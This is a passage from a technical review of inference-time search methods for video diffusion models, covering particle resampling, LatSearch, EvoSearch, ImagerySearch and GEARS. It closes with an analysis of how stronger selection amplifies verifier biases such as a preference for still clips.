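The difference potential favours A, which improved most, while the maximum potential favours B, which has the highest score. The difference potential ignores B's lead because it already rewarded B's score of 1.2 at the previous step, when B was likely to be copied. The maximum potential rewards the same score again at every step. With the difference potential, a typical draw would be A, A, A and D.

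Singhal and colleagues compared the potentials on four text-to-image models using GenEval, which tests whether an image shows what the prompt asks for. With four particles, the maximum potential beat the difference potential by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points. With eight, the gap shrank to between 0.3 and 2 points, as expected if both approach the same distribution. One reason for the gap is that their guiding score, ImageReward, stays between −2 and 2. A particle that reaches 2 early cannot score higher, so the difference potential gives it no extra weight in later resampling.

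Resampling was only moderately better than best-of-N in these experiments. For Stable Diffusion XL, the GenEval score was 55.7 without search, 63.5 with best-of-4 and 64.9 with four particles and the maximum potential, so most of the improvement came from having four candidates.

### When few particles survive

Copying makes the particles more alike. In the example with the difference potential, there is a 28% chance that all four new particles are copies of A. Even when the scores carry no information and all four particles have equal weights, a random draw keeps an average of 2.7 different ones. After several rounds, all of them probably descend from one starting noise. The search then explores variations of a single video and cannot recover the alternatives it discarded if an early score was wrong.

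A common safeguard is to resample only when the weights have become very unequal. *SteeringTTA* (2025), which applies Feynman–Kac steering to damaged images, measures this with the effective sample size:

ESS = 1/(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_k²)

where the weights w add up to 1. It equals k when all weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. *SteeringTTA* resamples when the value falls below k/2. In the example, the difference potential gives 1.8, which is below the threshold of 2, and the maximum potential gives 2.4, which is above it.

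Singhal and colleagues also limit resampling to a few steps, since a latent changes little from one step to the next. They still found that the maximum potential left less variety among the particles than the difference potential did. *Multi-property Feynman-Kac Steering of Crystal Diffusion Models* (2026) describes two further remedies. A method for generating text stops resampling in the final stage, and the paper's own method for crystals erases and regenerates part of each structure so that copies become different.

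Beam search can lose variety too, because all B places can go to continuations of the same beam. However, at a budget of 32, Oshima and colleagues measured more variety among videos from beam search than among those from best-of-N or greedy search. They compared the videos' ViCLIP features, which capture content better than they capture small differences in movement.

### Particle methods on video

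Feynman–Kac steering did not beat best-of-N when Oshima and colleagues tried it on video, which they attribute to resampling too rarely. The scale of the guiding score is a likely cause. Singhal and colleagues used λ = 10 with ImageReward, whose scores can differ by as much as four points, but the weighted VBench score varies much less between candidates. At λ = 10, four particles with scores of 0.43, 0.44, 0.46 and 0.48 have an effective sample size of 3.85, so a search that resamples only when this falls below 2 would not resample. The negative result may therefore reflect this setting more than SMC itself, and a fair test would need a λ suited to the verifier.

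*SteerX* (Park, Go and colleagues, 2025) had more success with a verifier for scene geometry. It aims to generate videos from which a program can reconstruct a three-dimensional scene, including scenes that change over time. For moving scenes, the reconstruction model MonST3R estimates the camera's path, the position of each visible point and which parts of the picture are moving. The verifier takes image features of the background from half of the frames, places them in the reconstructed space and projects them into the other frames. The score is the similarity between the projected and actual features, so it is high when the background looks like one solid place seen from different positions.

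SteerX uses the maximum potential with λ = 10 and up to four particles, and resamples only twice during generation for moving scenes. The table shows the results for 98 prompts that describe camera movements.

| Method | Mochi, geometry | Mochi, aesthetic quality | HunyuanVideo, geometry | HunyuanVideo, aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.884 | 0.491 | 0.911 | 0.549 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.912 | 0.498 | 0.931 | 0.551 |
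| SteerX, late resampling | 0.910 | 0.488 | 0.931 | 0.555 |
| SteerX, evenly spaced | 0.918 | 0.490 | 0.943 | 0.556 |
| SteerX, early resampling | 0.929 | 0.500 | 0.964 | 0.555 |

Early resampling gave the best geometry with both generators, while late resampling was no better than best-of-4. This seems to conflict with Baraldi and colleagues, who found that early scores predict final ones poorly. Park and colleagues explain that the generator determines the camera's path and the overall structure early, so a geometric verifier can score them before the details are visible. Copies made late also have little time to diverge. The best time to resample therefore depends on what the verifier measures.

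The geometry score guided the search, so its rise is expected. The changes in aesthetic quality are small. A search could also exploit the geometry score, because a frozen video would score close to the maximum, as it does on VBench's consistency metrics. The verifier excludes moving objects, so they neither lower nor raise the score.

Park and colleagues measured motion in a separate test in which CogVideoX animated 355 images. Dynamic degree was 15.8% without search, 14.3% with best-of-4 and 17.0% with SteerX. Each search method differed from no search by only about five clips, which could easily be chance, though the pattern would fit resampling being less prone than best-of-N to choosing still videos. The results do show that SteerX did not improve geometry by removing what little motion there was.

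The paper's mathematical analysis also shows that the final distribution deviates from the target by an amount that grows with λ times the largest error in scoring a clean estimate. The method should therefore fail when selection is strong and scoring errors are large. These errors are largest for blurry early estimates.

A newer method, *PartiCam* (2026), uses SMC on video latents to make the camera follow a given path. It also concentrates on early denoising to move the particles into high-reward regions.

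### Scoring the latent directly

If a verifier can score noisy latents directly, there is no need to estimate the finished video. Singhal and colleagues tested this on images by steering a model towards requested ImageNet classes, first with a classifier applied to estimates of the clean image and then with one trained on noisy images. With the difference potential, switching to the second classifier raised the average probability of the requested class from 0.59 to 0.88.

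*LatSearch* applies the idea to video. Its reward model takes a latent, the denoising step number and the prompt. A small network divides the latent into blocks and converts them into a form that a vision-language model from the Qwen2-VL family can process. The reward model outputs separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment, as VideoReward does.

The training data consist of 5,000 videos that a generator made from 1,000 prompts, with the latents saved at several steps. An existing verifier can score only the finished videos, so each unfinished latent z_t needs a target derived from the final score r. *LatSearch* multiplies that score by the latent's similarity to the finished latent z₀:

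target = s_t·r, where s_t = ½·(1 + cos(z_t, z₀))

Pure noise has a cosine similarity of about 0 to the finished latent, so s_t starts near 0.5 and rises to 1. The early targets are therefore closer to zero and closer together, which reflects how little information an early latent contains about the finished one.

This rule can favor the wrong latent when scores have no natural zero, as with VideoReward. Suppose two videos both have a final score of −2, and their latents at some step have similarities of 0.7 and 0.8. Multiplying gives targets of −1.4 and −1.6, so the latent further from its finished video gets the better target. If the final scores were +2, the closer latent would get the better target. A second training objective limits this problem. It omits the similarity factor and trains the model to give the higher score to whichever of two latents has the higher-scoring finished video.

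On test data, the model ordered pairs correctly 75.0% of the time after 10 of 50 steps and 77.1% after 30 steps. Without the pairwise objective, the figures were 71.9% and 73.9%. At step 10, accuracy was highest for text alignment (80.5%) and lowest for motion quality (71.0%). These figures measure agreement with labels derived from finished videos, not with human judgments. They may also overstate how well the model can guide a search, which has to choose between candidates for the same prompt. The test set has about 1,000 videos, roughly five per prompt, so most of the 446,000 test pairs probably compare videos for different prompts.

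### How LatSearch selects candidates

The search starts from one base noise and mixes it with different random noises to create N candidates, usually six. It scores them after steps 10, 15 and 20 and converts the scores into weights:

π_i = exp(τ·r_i)/Σ exp(τ·r_j)

It then draws N times at random according to these weights. Copies would be wasted because *LatSearch* uses a deterministic sampler, so the search deletes duplicates and keeps each candidate that it drew at least once. A candidate survives with probability

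1 − (1 − π_i)^N

With six candidates, one with a weight of 0.5 survives resampling 98% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.05 survives 26% of the time. Because resampling is random, a good candidate can survive a single wrong score.

The search also adds up each candidate's weights over the scoring steps. After step 20 it keeps only the candidate with the highest sum and denoises it to the end. If the weights are nearly equal, about four of the six candidates survive the first draw and between two and three survive the second. The total is then about 60 + 20 + 14 + 30 = 124 denoising steps, or 2.5 times the number needed for one video. The measured factor was 2.36.

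The table shows VBench-2.0 results for 33-frame clips from the smallest Wan 2.1 model. EvoSearch is the evolutionary search by He, Liang and colleagues.

| Method | Sampler | VBench-2.0 average | Seconds per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | UniPC | 51.90 | 77 |
| Best-of-4 with VideoReward | UniPC | 52.80 | 284 |
| *LatSearch*, 4 candidates | UniPC | 52.81 | 133 |
| *LatSearch*, 6 candidates | UniPC | 53.84 | 182 |
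| *LatSearch*, 8 candidates | UniPC | 54.13 | 226 |
| EvoSearch | DPM-Solver++ | 55.01 | 784 |
| *LatSearch*, 6 candidates | DPM-Solver++ | 55.25 | 164 |

The main claim of *LatSearch* is a reduction in running time of up to 79%, from 784 seconds with EvoSearch to 164 seconds. The search still takes more than twice as long as generating one video. The comparison with best-of-4 is more informative about early selection, because both searches begin with four candidates and use the same sampler. *LatSearch* reached the same average as best-of-4 in less than half the time.

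Most of the time *LatSearch* saves over EvoSearch comes from dropping candidates early. EvoSearch spent 757 seconds on denoising and 32 on decoding, while *LatSearch* spent 156 seconds on denoising and 2 on decoding. Decoding one clip takes about 1.9 seconds, so a search with *LatSearch*'s schedule could decode all of its roughly 13 clean estimates in about 25 seconds and still be far faster than EvoSearch. A latent reward model saves much more decoding time in a method like beam search, which scores hundreds of estimates.

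The largest reported gain in quality, 3.35 points, comes from combining the search with a different sampler. With the original sampler, the gain is 1.94 points. The result with the new sampler also depends heavily on one of the 18 dimensions, multi-view consistency, which rose from 35.3 to 67.9. Without this rise, the average would be about 53.6, below EvoSearch's. The sampler alone does not explain the rise, since EvoSearch used the same one and scored 29.6 on that dimension. Clips with little camera movement would score well on multi-view consistency, but the score for following camera instructions also rose, from 13.3 to 18.5, which makes a general loss of camera movement less likely.

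Scores on several other dimensions that require visible change are evidence against a drift towards still videos. With six candidates and the original sampler, the score for requested changes to attributes such as colour rose from 11.4 to 15.4, and the score for performing actions in the right order rose from 16.8 to 20.9.

The paper varied the parts of the method one at a time:

| Variation | VBench-2.0 average |
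|---|---|
| Full method: cosine similarity, scoring at steps 10, 15 and 20, τ = 1 | 53.84 |
| Always keep the highest accumulated scores, no random draw | 53.42 |
| Same final score as target for every step | 52.31 |
| Similarity based on squared distance | 52.74 |
| Scoring at steps 10 and 15 only | 52.17 |
| Scoring at steps 10, 15, 20 and 25 | 53.22 |
| Scoring at steps 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 | 52.34 |
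| τ = 0.5 | 53.56 |
| τ = 2 | 53.33 |

The full method is best in every comparison, but many of the differences are probably too small to be reliable. Adding scores at steps 25 and 30 lowered the average by 1.5 points, although the reward model is more accurate at those steps. The paper attributes the drop to accumulated errors in the similarity-based targets. Random variation could also explain it, and if so, it could also account for the 0.42-point advantage of random drawing.

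The improvement over no search also appeared with other generators, which makes it more convincing. The average rose by 1.0 point with the 14-billion-parameter Wan model, 3.0 with CogVideoX-2B and 2.1 with CogVideoX-5B. However, CogVideoX-2B's score for rendering people fell from 81.6 to 77.1. The gains were smaller for longer or higher-resolution videos, at 1.4 points for five-second clips and 0.8 for 720p clips.

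Thirty people also compared 40 pairs of videos made with and without the search. They preferred the searched video 72% of the time for visual quality, 75% for motion quality and 79% for fit to the prompt. This is the best evidence that the search improves more than an automatic score. However, it compares *LatSearch* only with a single unsearched video, so it doesn't show whether people would also prefer its videos to those from best-of-4. The two methods had almost the same VBench-2.0 average when both started with four candidates.

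## Evolutionary search and repair of weak candidates

Best-of-N, beam search and particle resampling all depend on the initial noise samples they draw. A particle method can copy a promising latent and add fresh noise to each copy, but it never changes the initial noise, which largely determines a scene's layout. If none of ten initial samples leads to a lion doing a handstand, resampling is unlikely to produce one.

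EvoSearch, the method of He, Liang and colleagues, makes new starting noises out of the best old ones. In a small test, they trained a model to generate points on a plane and rewarded points for lying close to a circle of radius 2:

r(X, Y) = −|X² + Y² − 4|

The model's own points had an average reward of −17.42 because most of them lay far outside the circle. In the conference version, He, Liang and colleagues report averages of −1.90 for best-of-N, −1.47 for particle resampling and −0.74 for EvoSearch. The ideal target distribution averages −0.57. EvoSearch was also the only search that reached every cluster of the target. But the reward in this test is correct everywhere, so no search could exploit it. With a real verifier, a search that reaches rarer samples can also find more samples that the verifier overrates.

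### How EvoSearch works

EvoSearch starts with a set of pure noises and improves it over several generations. Each generation goes through the same steps:

1. The search denoises every candidate to a finished video and scores it.
2. It copies a few of the highest-scoring candidates, called elites, into the next generation unchanged.
3. It picks parents for the remaining places and makes a small random change to each one, called a mutation.
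4. It moves on to the next scheduled denoising step and repeats the process with the latents at that step.

An evolution schedule lists the denoising steps at which the search selects and mutates candidates. A latent changes little from one step to the next, so a few evenly spaced steps are enough. A population schedule sets the number of candidates in each generation. The search also saves each candidate's latents at the scheduled steps. This lets later generations start partway through denoising and keeps good latents from earlier generations available for selection.

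The cost is the number of candidates in each generation times the steps they still have to run. In one image experiment, the generations had 60, 40 and 50 candidates with 50, 50 and 40 steps left:

60·50 + 40·50 + 50·40 = 7,000 steps

That is as much as generating 140 complete images.

Scoring finished videos avoids the errors that other searches make when they score blurry estimates of the clean video early in denoising. The score is still uncertain, because it comes from only one of the videos that the latent could become. Scoring finished videos also takes a lot of computation. When *LatSearch* timed EvoSearch on the smallest Wan model, a search took about ten times as long as generating one video. *PhyEditBench* (2026), which adapts EvoSearch to animate still images, reduces the computation by searching only once, at the end of generation.

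### Choosing parents

EvoSearch chooses a parent by tournament selection, which means drawing a few candidates at random and taking the best of them. With ten candidates and tournaments of three, the best candidate wins 30% of the time, the fifth best wins 8% of the time, and the two worst never win. These probabilities depend only on rank, so they are the same whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 4. The particle methods described earlier, by contrast, need a selection strength λ that suits the scale of the verifier's scores.

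Random selection also limits the damage from a wrong score, because a good candidate that the verifier ranks third or fourth can still become a parent. *GeoART* (2026), a paper on generating videos with a prescribed camera path, describes strict selection as brittle when scores are noisy, and its method also selects at random with probabilities based on rank. Tournaments can still narrow the search quickly. He, Liang and colleagues illustrate the method with an example in which the entire next generation descends from two of five candidates.

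### Mutating noise without spoiling it

For the starting noise, the mutation rule is

x_child = √(1 − β²)·x_parent + β·ε

Here ε is fresh Gaussian noise and β sets the size of the change. At β = 0 the child is a copy of its parent, and at β = 1 it is new noise.

The generator expects starting noise in which every number comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The rule preserves this distribution. A sum of independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, its mean is still 0, and its variance is

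(1 − β²)·1 + β²·1 = 1

Adding β·ε to the parent would raise the variance from 1 to 1 + β². With β = 0.3, the value He, Liang and colleagues used for images, ten such mutations would raise it to 1.9, and the generator would start from stronger noise than it was trained on. Under the actual rule, the variance stays at 1, and the correlation between parent and child is √0.91, or about 0.95.

The calculation assumes that the parent is an ordinary random draw, but the search chose it for its score. This matters little in practice, because the latent of a 33-frame Wan clip holds about 900,000 numbers, and picking the best of a few such noises hardly changes the overall mean and variance of those numbers.

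A partly denoised latent already contains a faint picture, so it no longer follows this Gaussian distribution. EvoSearch therefore uses a second rule for later steps:

x_child = x_parent + σ_t·ε

The strength σ_t is the amount of noise the stochastic sampler uses at that step. This rule leaves the latent slightly noisier than the generator expects. For example, if the latent contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.60 and the mutation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, the combined standard deviation is √(0.36 + 0.01), or about 0.61.

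### When mutation helps

Mutation is useful only if similar latents lead to videos of similar quality. He, Liang and colleagues support this assumption with two-dimensional maps of latents from two image models, in which neighbouring points tend to have similar scores. Such maps can distort distances, and there is no equivalent map for video.

If the assumption holds, the advantage can be large. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution, and parent and child scores have a correlation of 0.9. The best of 30 random videos is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. Eight children of that video would average 1.84, and the best of them would reach about 2.46. Two more generations of eight would bring the best score to about 3.17. The search would have generated 54 videos, while best-of-N would need nearly 800 to reach the same score. With a correlation of 0, the children would be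 no better than random videos.

This calculation is only about scores, however, and a score 3.17 standard deviations above the mean is more likely to reflect a flaw in the verifier than one 2.04 above it. He, Liang and colleagues argue that EvoSearch partly avoids verifier hacking because it keeps its candidates varied. With ten images for each of ten prompts, their measure of variety was 1.34 for EvoSearch, 0.94 for particle resampling and 0.62 for best-of-N. Variety helps the search avoid getting stuck on one kind of image, but it does not correct the verifier, which still picks the winning candidate.

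The ablations, which changed one part of the method at a time, used only Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image model. The size of the first generation mattered most, and starting with too few noises lowered the score considerably. The choice of steps in the evolution schedule had less effect.

### How to read the gains on VideoReward

EvoSearch used VideoReward as its guiding score for video. With the smallest Wan model, it outperformed best-of-N by 32.8% and particle resampling by 14.1%, according to He, Liang and colleagues. With HunyuanVideo, the figures were 23.6% and 20.6%. On prompts from another collection, VideoGen-Eval, they were 22.8% and 18.1%.

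These percentages are hard to interpret because VideoReward's scores have no natural zero. Adding the same number to every score would change the percentages but not the differences between scores. He, Liang and colleagues also compared the smallest Wan model, using EvoSearch and five times its usual computation, with a single video from the 14-billion-parameter model. The smaller model scored −0.15 and the larger one −1.24, a difference of 1.09, which is 88% of 1.24. If every score were 10 points higher, they would score 9.85 and 8.76, and the improvement would be 12%.

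The size of the 32.8% gain in points therefore depends on the best-of-N score. If best-of-N scored −0.5, the gain would be about 0.16 points, and if it scored −2, about 0.66 points. The difference in points would be more informative, especially alongside the usual spread in scores between videos for the same prompt.

The percentages also come from VideoReward, the score that EvoSearch optimises. EvoSearch raised that score more than the other two searches did, but its results on held-out metrics were mixed.

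### Adapting the search to unusual prompts

EvoSearch uses the same schedules for every prompt. In *ImagerySearch*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that unusual prompts need a wider search because they combine concepts that rarely appear together in training data. One of their examples is a camel that packs its belongings with care.

ImagerySearch first measures how unusual a prompt is. It picks out the main objects and actions, converts each into a vector with the text encoder T5, and computes the average distance D between the vectors. The number of candidates is then

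N = N_base·(1 + D)

The average distance is 0.33 for VBench prompts and 0.86 for the prompts Wu and colleagues wrote, so an average one of theirs gets about 40% more candidates than an average VBench prompt.

The guiding score also adapts. It combines VideoReward's scores for motion quality (MQ), text alignment (TA) and visual quality (VQ) with an optional fourth score:

R = (α·MQ + β·TA + γ·VQ + ω·R_other)·D

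All candidates for one prompt have the same D, so multiplying by D does not affect the choice between them, and any effect must come from the weights. *ImagerySearch* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, preprint) explains that visual and motion quality tend to favour the same videos, while text alignment favours others. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the weights of visual and motion quality at 1 and vary the weight of text alignment with the prompt. A higher text alignment weight helps a plain clip of a camel packing a bag outscore a prettier clip of a camel standing still.

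The search scores candidates at only four points during denoising, the first after five steps. According to the conference version of the paper, it scores a one-step estimate of the clean video at each point, but according to the preprint, it finishes each video before scoring it. Finishing each video takes far more compute, but Baraldi and colleagues found that VideoReward's scores for one-step estimates this early in denoising can be close to useless.

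### Results on LDT-Bench

Wu and colleagues also built LDT-Bench, a benchmark of unusual prompts. They collected 1,938 objects and 901 actions from existing datasets and paired each object and each action with the action furthest from it in meaning. GPT-4o turned the 320 most distant pairs into full sentences, which another language model and human annotators checked. In the evaluation, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL checks whether the requested objects and actions appear, GPT-4o looks for anomalies, and the image model Q-Align rates quality and aesthetics.

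| Part of the score, with Wan 2.1 | No search | Video-T1 | EvoSearch | ImagerySearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and actions | 1.66 | 1.91 | 1.92 | 2.01 |
| Quality and aesthetics | 31.62 | 38.16 | 36.10 | 36.82 |
| Anomalies | 15.00 | 14.68 | 16.46 | 18.28 |
| Sum | 48.28 | 54.75 | 54.48 | 57.11 |

Higher is better in every row. The gain over no search is 8.83 points on a sum of three scores, a relative gain of 18%, though Wu and colleagues describe it as 8.83%. The check for objects and actions, the benchmark's main purpose, contributes only 0.35 of those points because its scale is much smaller. Quality and aesthetics contribute the most, 5.20 points. According to the preprint, Q-Align scores this part from only the first frame of each video, so a clip that never moves could earn full marks.

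The second test scored videos for the same unusual prompts on six VBench metrics. Because dynamic degree counts as much as each of the other five, a loss of motion is easy to see.

| Method, with Wan 2.1 | Dynamic degree | Subject consistency | Imaging quality | Average of six metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 82.85 | 90.25 | 58.25 | 78.53 |
| Video-T1 | 54.05 | 94.80 | 60.25 | 76.88 |
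| EvoSearch | 80.95 | 94.55 | 68.90 | 82.08 |
| Best-of-N | 83.01 | 94.63 | 68.10 | 82.64 |
| ImagerySearch, fixed search size | 70.00 | 95.50 | 70.80 | 81.22 |
| ImagerySearch | 84.05 | 95.90 | 69.20 | 83.48 |

Video-T1 lost almost 29 points of dynamic degree while its subject consistency rose. Best-of-N search showed no loss of motion in an ablation that replaced only the search strategy. For a generator like Wan, Video-T1 is also a best-of-N search. If Video-T1 ran with its own verifiers, the choice of verifier probably caused the difference in motion.

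ImagerySearch also lost motion when its search size was fixed, and the adaptive version's whole advantage over the fixed one comes from its higher dynamic degree. The paper does not explain why fixing the size would reduce motion. ImagerySearch's advantage over best-of-N is also uncertain. Its average is 83.10 in the ablation table but 83.48 elsewhere, and this 0.38-point difference is almost as large as its 0.46-point lead over best-of-N in the ablation table.

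### Repairing candidates instead of discarding them

ImagerySearch and EvoSearch still discard most of the videos they generate. GEARS (He, Duan et al.) is designed to salvage those that fail in only one respect.

GEARS edits a finished video by adding noise to it and denoising it again under a different prompt. For a flow model, the noise is mixed in the same way as in training, and the noise level t controls how much can change. At t = 0.6, the latent contains more noise than video, so the generator can change the movement while usually keeping the subject and setting. At t = 0.3, the latent contains more video than noise, so the generator can change only textures and details. GEARS therefore repairs motion first, at 0.6, and then appearance, at 0.3.

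In the standard setting, the search proceeds as follows:

1. The generator produces six complete videos, and VideoReward scores their visual quality, motion quality and text alignment.
2. The search drops the videos that match the prompt worst until four remain, because editing can rarely supply missing content.
3. It ranks the four by motion quality, keeps the best two and sends the other two for repair.
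4. A vision-language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, receives four frames of each weak video, its score and the prompt. It writes a new prompt with the same meaning but more emphasis on what is lacking.
5. The search adds noise to the weak video and denoises it under the new prompt. The repaired videos then rejoin the strong ones.
6. The search repeats the selection and repair at the lower noise level, this time ranking by visual quality. At the end it returns the video with the highest sum of the three scores.

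He, Duan and colleagues trace one candidate video generated from a prompt that describes a fat rabbit in a purple robe walking through a fantasy landscape. The rabbit and the landscape look good, but the rabbit hardly walks. Its low motion score gives the video a poor total, so best-of-N would discard it. GEARS adds noise up to 0.6 and denoises the video under a prompt that emphasizes the walking. The rabbit now moves across the scene in the same robe and setting. A second repair improves the details, and the video wins the final comparison.

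He, Duan and colleagues checked the first repair by measuring optical flow after subtracting the background motion, and found that the rabbit itself moved more. This check is independent of VideoReward, but it covers only one chosen example. In another example, a beach scene has good waves but lacks the cyberpunk style the prompt requires. The search repairs it at 0.3, adding neon structures and leaving the coastline in place.

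The repair depends on VideoReward detecting that the rabbit hardly moves. If the verifier gave a nearly still clip a high motion score, GEARS would keep that clip as one of its strong candidates.

### Controlling the noise during repair

The repaired video has already changed twice, through the added noise and the new prompt, so too much further randomness can distort the subject. GEARS uses a stochastic sampler that calculates its noise more precisely. When a step goes from noise level u to a lower level u′, the variance of the noise that the sampler adds is

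η²·[ln((1 − u′)/(1 − u)) − (u − u′)]

where η sets the overall amount of randomness. The formula is the exact integral of u/(1 − u), the noise strength, over the step. A simpler sampler uses the strength at the start of the step throughout. For a step from 0.6 to 0.5 with η = 1, the exact variance is 0.123, while the simpler calculation gives 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, or 22% too much.

### Ablations and cost of GEARS

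He, Duan and colleagues tested different repair schedules with the smallest Wan model. The table gives VBench totals on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Noise levels for motion repair | Noise levels for appearance repair | VBench total |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 81.92 |
| 0.6 | None | 82.21 |
| None | 0.3 | 82.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 83.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.45, 0.3 | 83.04 |
| 0.6, 0.45 | 0.3 | 83.92 |
| 0.75, 0.6 | 0.3 | 84.10 |

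Repairing both motion and appearance raised the total by 1.83 points, more than twice the sum of the two separate gains. Repairing motion alone added 0.45 points, more than repairing appearance alone. These results support fixing motion first, but the baseline in the first row is weak. It is the plain model without any search, so the table cannot separate the benefit of repair from the benefit of choosing among six videos. Video-T1 with ten candidates scored 82.94 in the same tests, higher than both versions with a single repair.

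Another ablation varied the parts of the repair:

| Model that rewrites the prompt | Sampler | VBench total | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 81.92 | 96.87 | 96.74 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Standard | 82.81 | 97.82 | 96.89 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Standard | 83.25 | 98.07 | 96.92 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | More precise | 83.57 | 98.12 | 97.15 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | More precise | 83.75 | 98.15 | 97.27 |

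The sampler added 0.5 to 0.8 points, more than the larger language model did. The table has no row for adding noise and denoising again under the original prompt, so the contribution of the rewritten prompt is unknown. It also omits dynamic degree, which would show whether the motion repairs increase movement across many videos.

A repair takes less compute than a new video because it runs only part of the denoising process. A complete video takes 100 NFE in these experiments. Repairing one, two or three of the four candidates at each stage took 810, 900 and 990 NFE in total, so each extra pair of repairs added 90 NFE, slightly less than one new video. The VBench totals for these three settings were 83.59, 83.75 and 83.84. With a budget of 400 NFE, GEARS and EvoSearch both did worse than Video-T1, so it is better to use the first few hundred NFE for new videos.

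He, Duan and colleagues also compared the small model, run with GEARS, to the 14-billion-parameter Wan model generating a single video. One PFLOP is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations. The times are for 33 frames on one H100 GPU.

| | Wan 1.3B with GEARS | Wan 14B, one video |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 52.77 PFLOPs | 50.53 PFLOPs |
| Time | 190 seconds | 200 seconds |
| VBench total | 83.75 | 83.69 |

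The generator used 51.92 of the 52.77 PFLOPs, VideoReward 0.70 and the language model about 0.15. With the search, the small model scores about as well as the large one for about the same computation, and human raters usually preferred its videos. However, the computation figure assumes that the language model is the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, while the score of 83.75 comes from Qwen3.5-Plus, which runs on a remote server. With Qwen3.5-9B the score is 83.57, slightly below the large model's.

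## Evidence that search exploits its verifier

An invented example shows how selection can turn an occasional fault into the usual result. Suppose that 10% of the clips a generator makes for some prompt are nearly still, and that the verifier ranks every still clip above every moving one. Best-of-N then returns a moving clip only if all N candidates move, so the chance of getting a still clip is

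1 − 0.9^N

If a generator produces a static clip one time in ten, the chance that at least one candidate is static is 34% with 4 candidates, 81% with 16 and 99.9% with 64. The chance rises with the number of candidates even though the generator doesn't change.

Most verifiers have a weaker bias. Suppose instead that scores for still clips and scores for moving clips are each normally distributed with the same spread, and that still clips score one standard deviation higher on average. A high-scoring moving clip can now beat an average still one. The table gives the chance that best-of-N returns a still clip.

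| Candidates | No bias | Still clips score one standard deviation higher | Still clips always rank first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 34% |
| 16 | 10% | 34% | 81% |
| 64 | 10% | 48% | 99.9% |

The weaker bias toward still clips slows the effect, but adding candidates still makes it worse. A still clip is 1.6 times as likely as a moving one to score one standard deviation above the moving clips' average, and 12 times as likely to score three standard deviations above it. More candidates raise the winning score further into this upper range, where still clips are over-represented.

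### How far best-of-N can move from the generator

Best-of-N can change the output only so much. Let u be the share of the generator's clips that score below a given clip. Best-of-N returns that clip N·u^(N−1) times as often as the generator produces it. The average logarithm of this ratio over the selected clips is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the generator's own distribution, and with natural logarithms it comes to

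log N − (N−1)/N

The formula is exact when no two clips have the same score. Ties make the divergence smaller, so in general the formula is an upper bound. It gives 0.64 for 4 candidates, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64.

Best-of-N sampling can make a fault at most N times as frequent. If a fault occurs in one clip out of 10,000, best-of-64 returns it at most 0.64% of the time, however highly the verifier scores it. This limit does not prevent common faults from becoming much more frequent. Going from 10% still clips to only still clips requires a divergence of log 10, or 2.30, which the divergence bound allows once there are 27 candidates.

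The limit is much looser for searches that select repeatedly. Greedy search picks the best of K noises at every denoising step, so the divergences from all the steps add up. With K = 8 and 50 steps, the bound is 50·(log 8 − 7/8), or about 60. The actual shift is probably far smaller, because the noises chosen at late steps change a clip very little, but the bound is too loose to rule out rare faults becoming common.

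### Selecting by a single metric

For each prompt, Oshima and colleagues took 64 generated clips and picked the highest-scoring one under each of six VBench metrics, then under a weighted combination of all six. The candidates were the same each time, so any difference between the selected clips came from the choice of verifier.

Clips selected for subject consistency, motion smoothness, aesthetic quality or imaging quality alone tended to lack movement, while those selected for dynamic degree often lost consistency from frame to frame. Selecting by text-video consistency worked better than the other single metrics, but the chosen clips could still have faults in individual frames. Some clips selected by a single metric also failed to show what the prompt described. The weighted combination of metrics gave more balanced clips.

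This result is qualitative. Oshima and colleagues show and describe frames from the winning clips, but they do not count the still clips or measure how much selecting by each metric reduced motion. The experiment therefore shows that the effect occurs with ordinary metrics and a realistic number of candidates, but not how often.

In their data, dynamic degree also correlated negatively with many of the other metrics, so clips with more motion tended to score lower on them. Even a modest negative correlation matters when selection is strong. If two normally distributed metrics have a correlation of −0.3, picking the best of 64 clips on one lowers the other by about 0.7 standard deviations on average.

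Oshima and colleagues also measured the trade-off by running beam search with Latte on MSR-VTT captions. They used weights they had chosen for other kinds of prompt and graded the results with VideoScore, which did not guide the search.

| Weights in the guiding score | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 2.32 | 2.01 | 2.91 |
| Chosen for MSR-VTT | 2.50 | 2.27 | 2.88 |
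| Chosen for moderate motion | 2.49 | 2.26 | 2.89 |
| Chosen for vigorous motion | 2.36 | 2.03 | 2.90 |

The weights for vigorous motion preserved the motion grade best but eliminated nearly all the improvement in quality and consistency. The motion grades differed only slightly, though, so search with the first two sets of weights lost very little motion by this measure.

Video-T1's dynamic degree fell by almost 29 points in the ImagerySearch tests, probably because of its verifiers. This is still the largest measured loss of motion.

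### EvoSearch on scores it did not optimise

The most detailed test of a search on held-out scores comes from He, Liang and colleagues. They used VideoReward to guide best-of-N, particle resampling and EvoSearch, then graded the selected clips on six other scores, five from VBench-2.0 and one, aesthetic quality, from VBench.

| Method | Semantic | Physics | Dynamic | Composition | Human fidelity | Aesthetic | Average |
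|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 1.3B, no search | 16.83 | 64.44 | 13.18 | 38.08 | 82.98 | 64.01 | 46.59 |
| Best-of-N | 13.67 | 56.10 | 15.38 | 44.71 | 87.58 | 64.84 | 47.04 |
| Particle resampling | 12.67 | 56.41 | 13.18 | 39.43 | 86.13 | 64.54 | 45.39 |
| EvoSearch | 15.51 | 57.50 | 16.48 | 51.57 | 86.84 | 64.35 | 48.71 |
| HunyuanVideo, no search | 16.11 | 56.10 | 8.79 | 47.89 | 90.28 | 66.31 | 47.58 |
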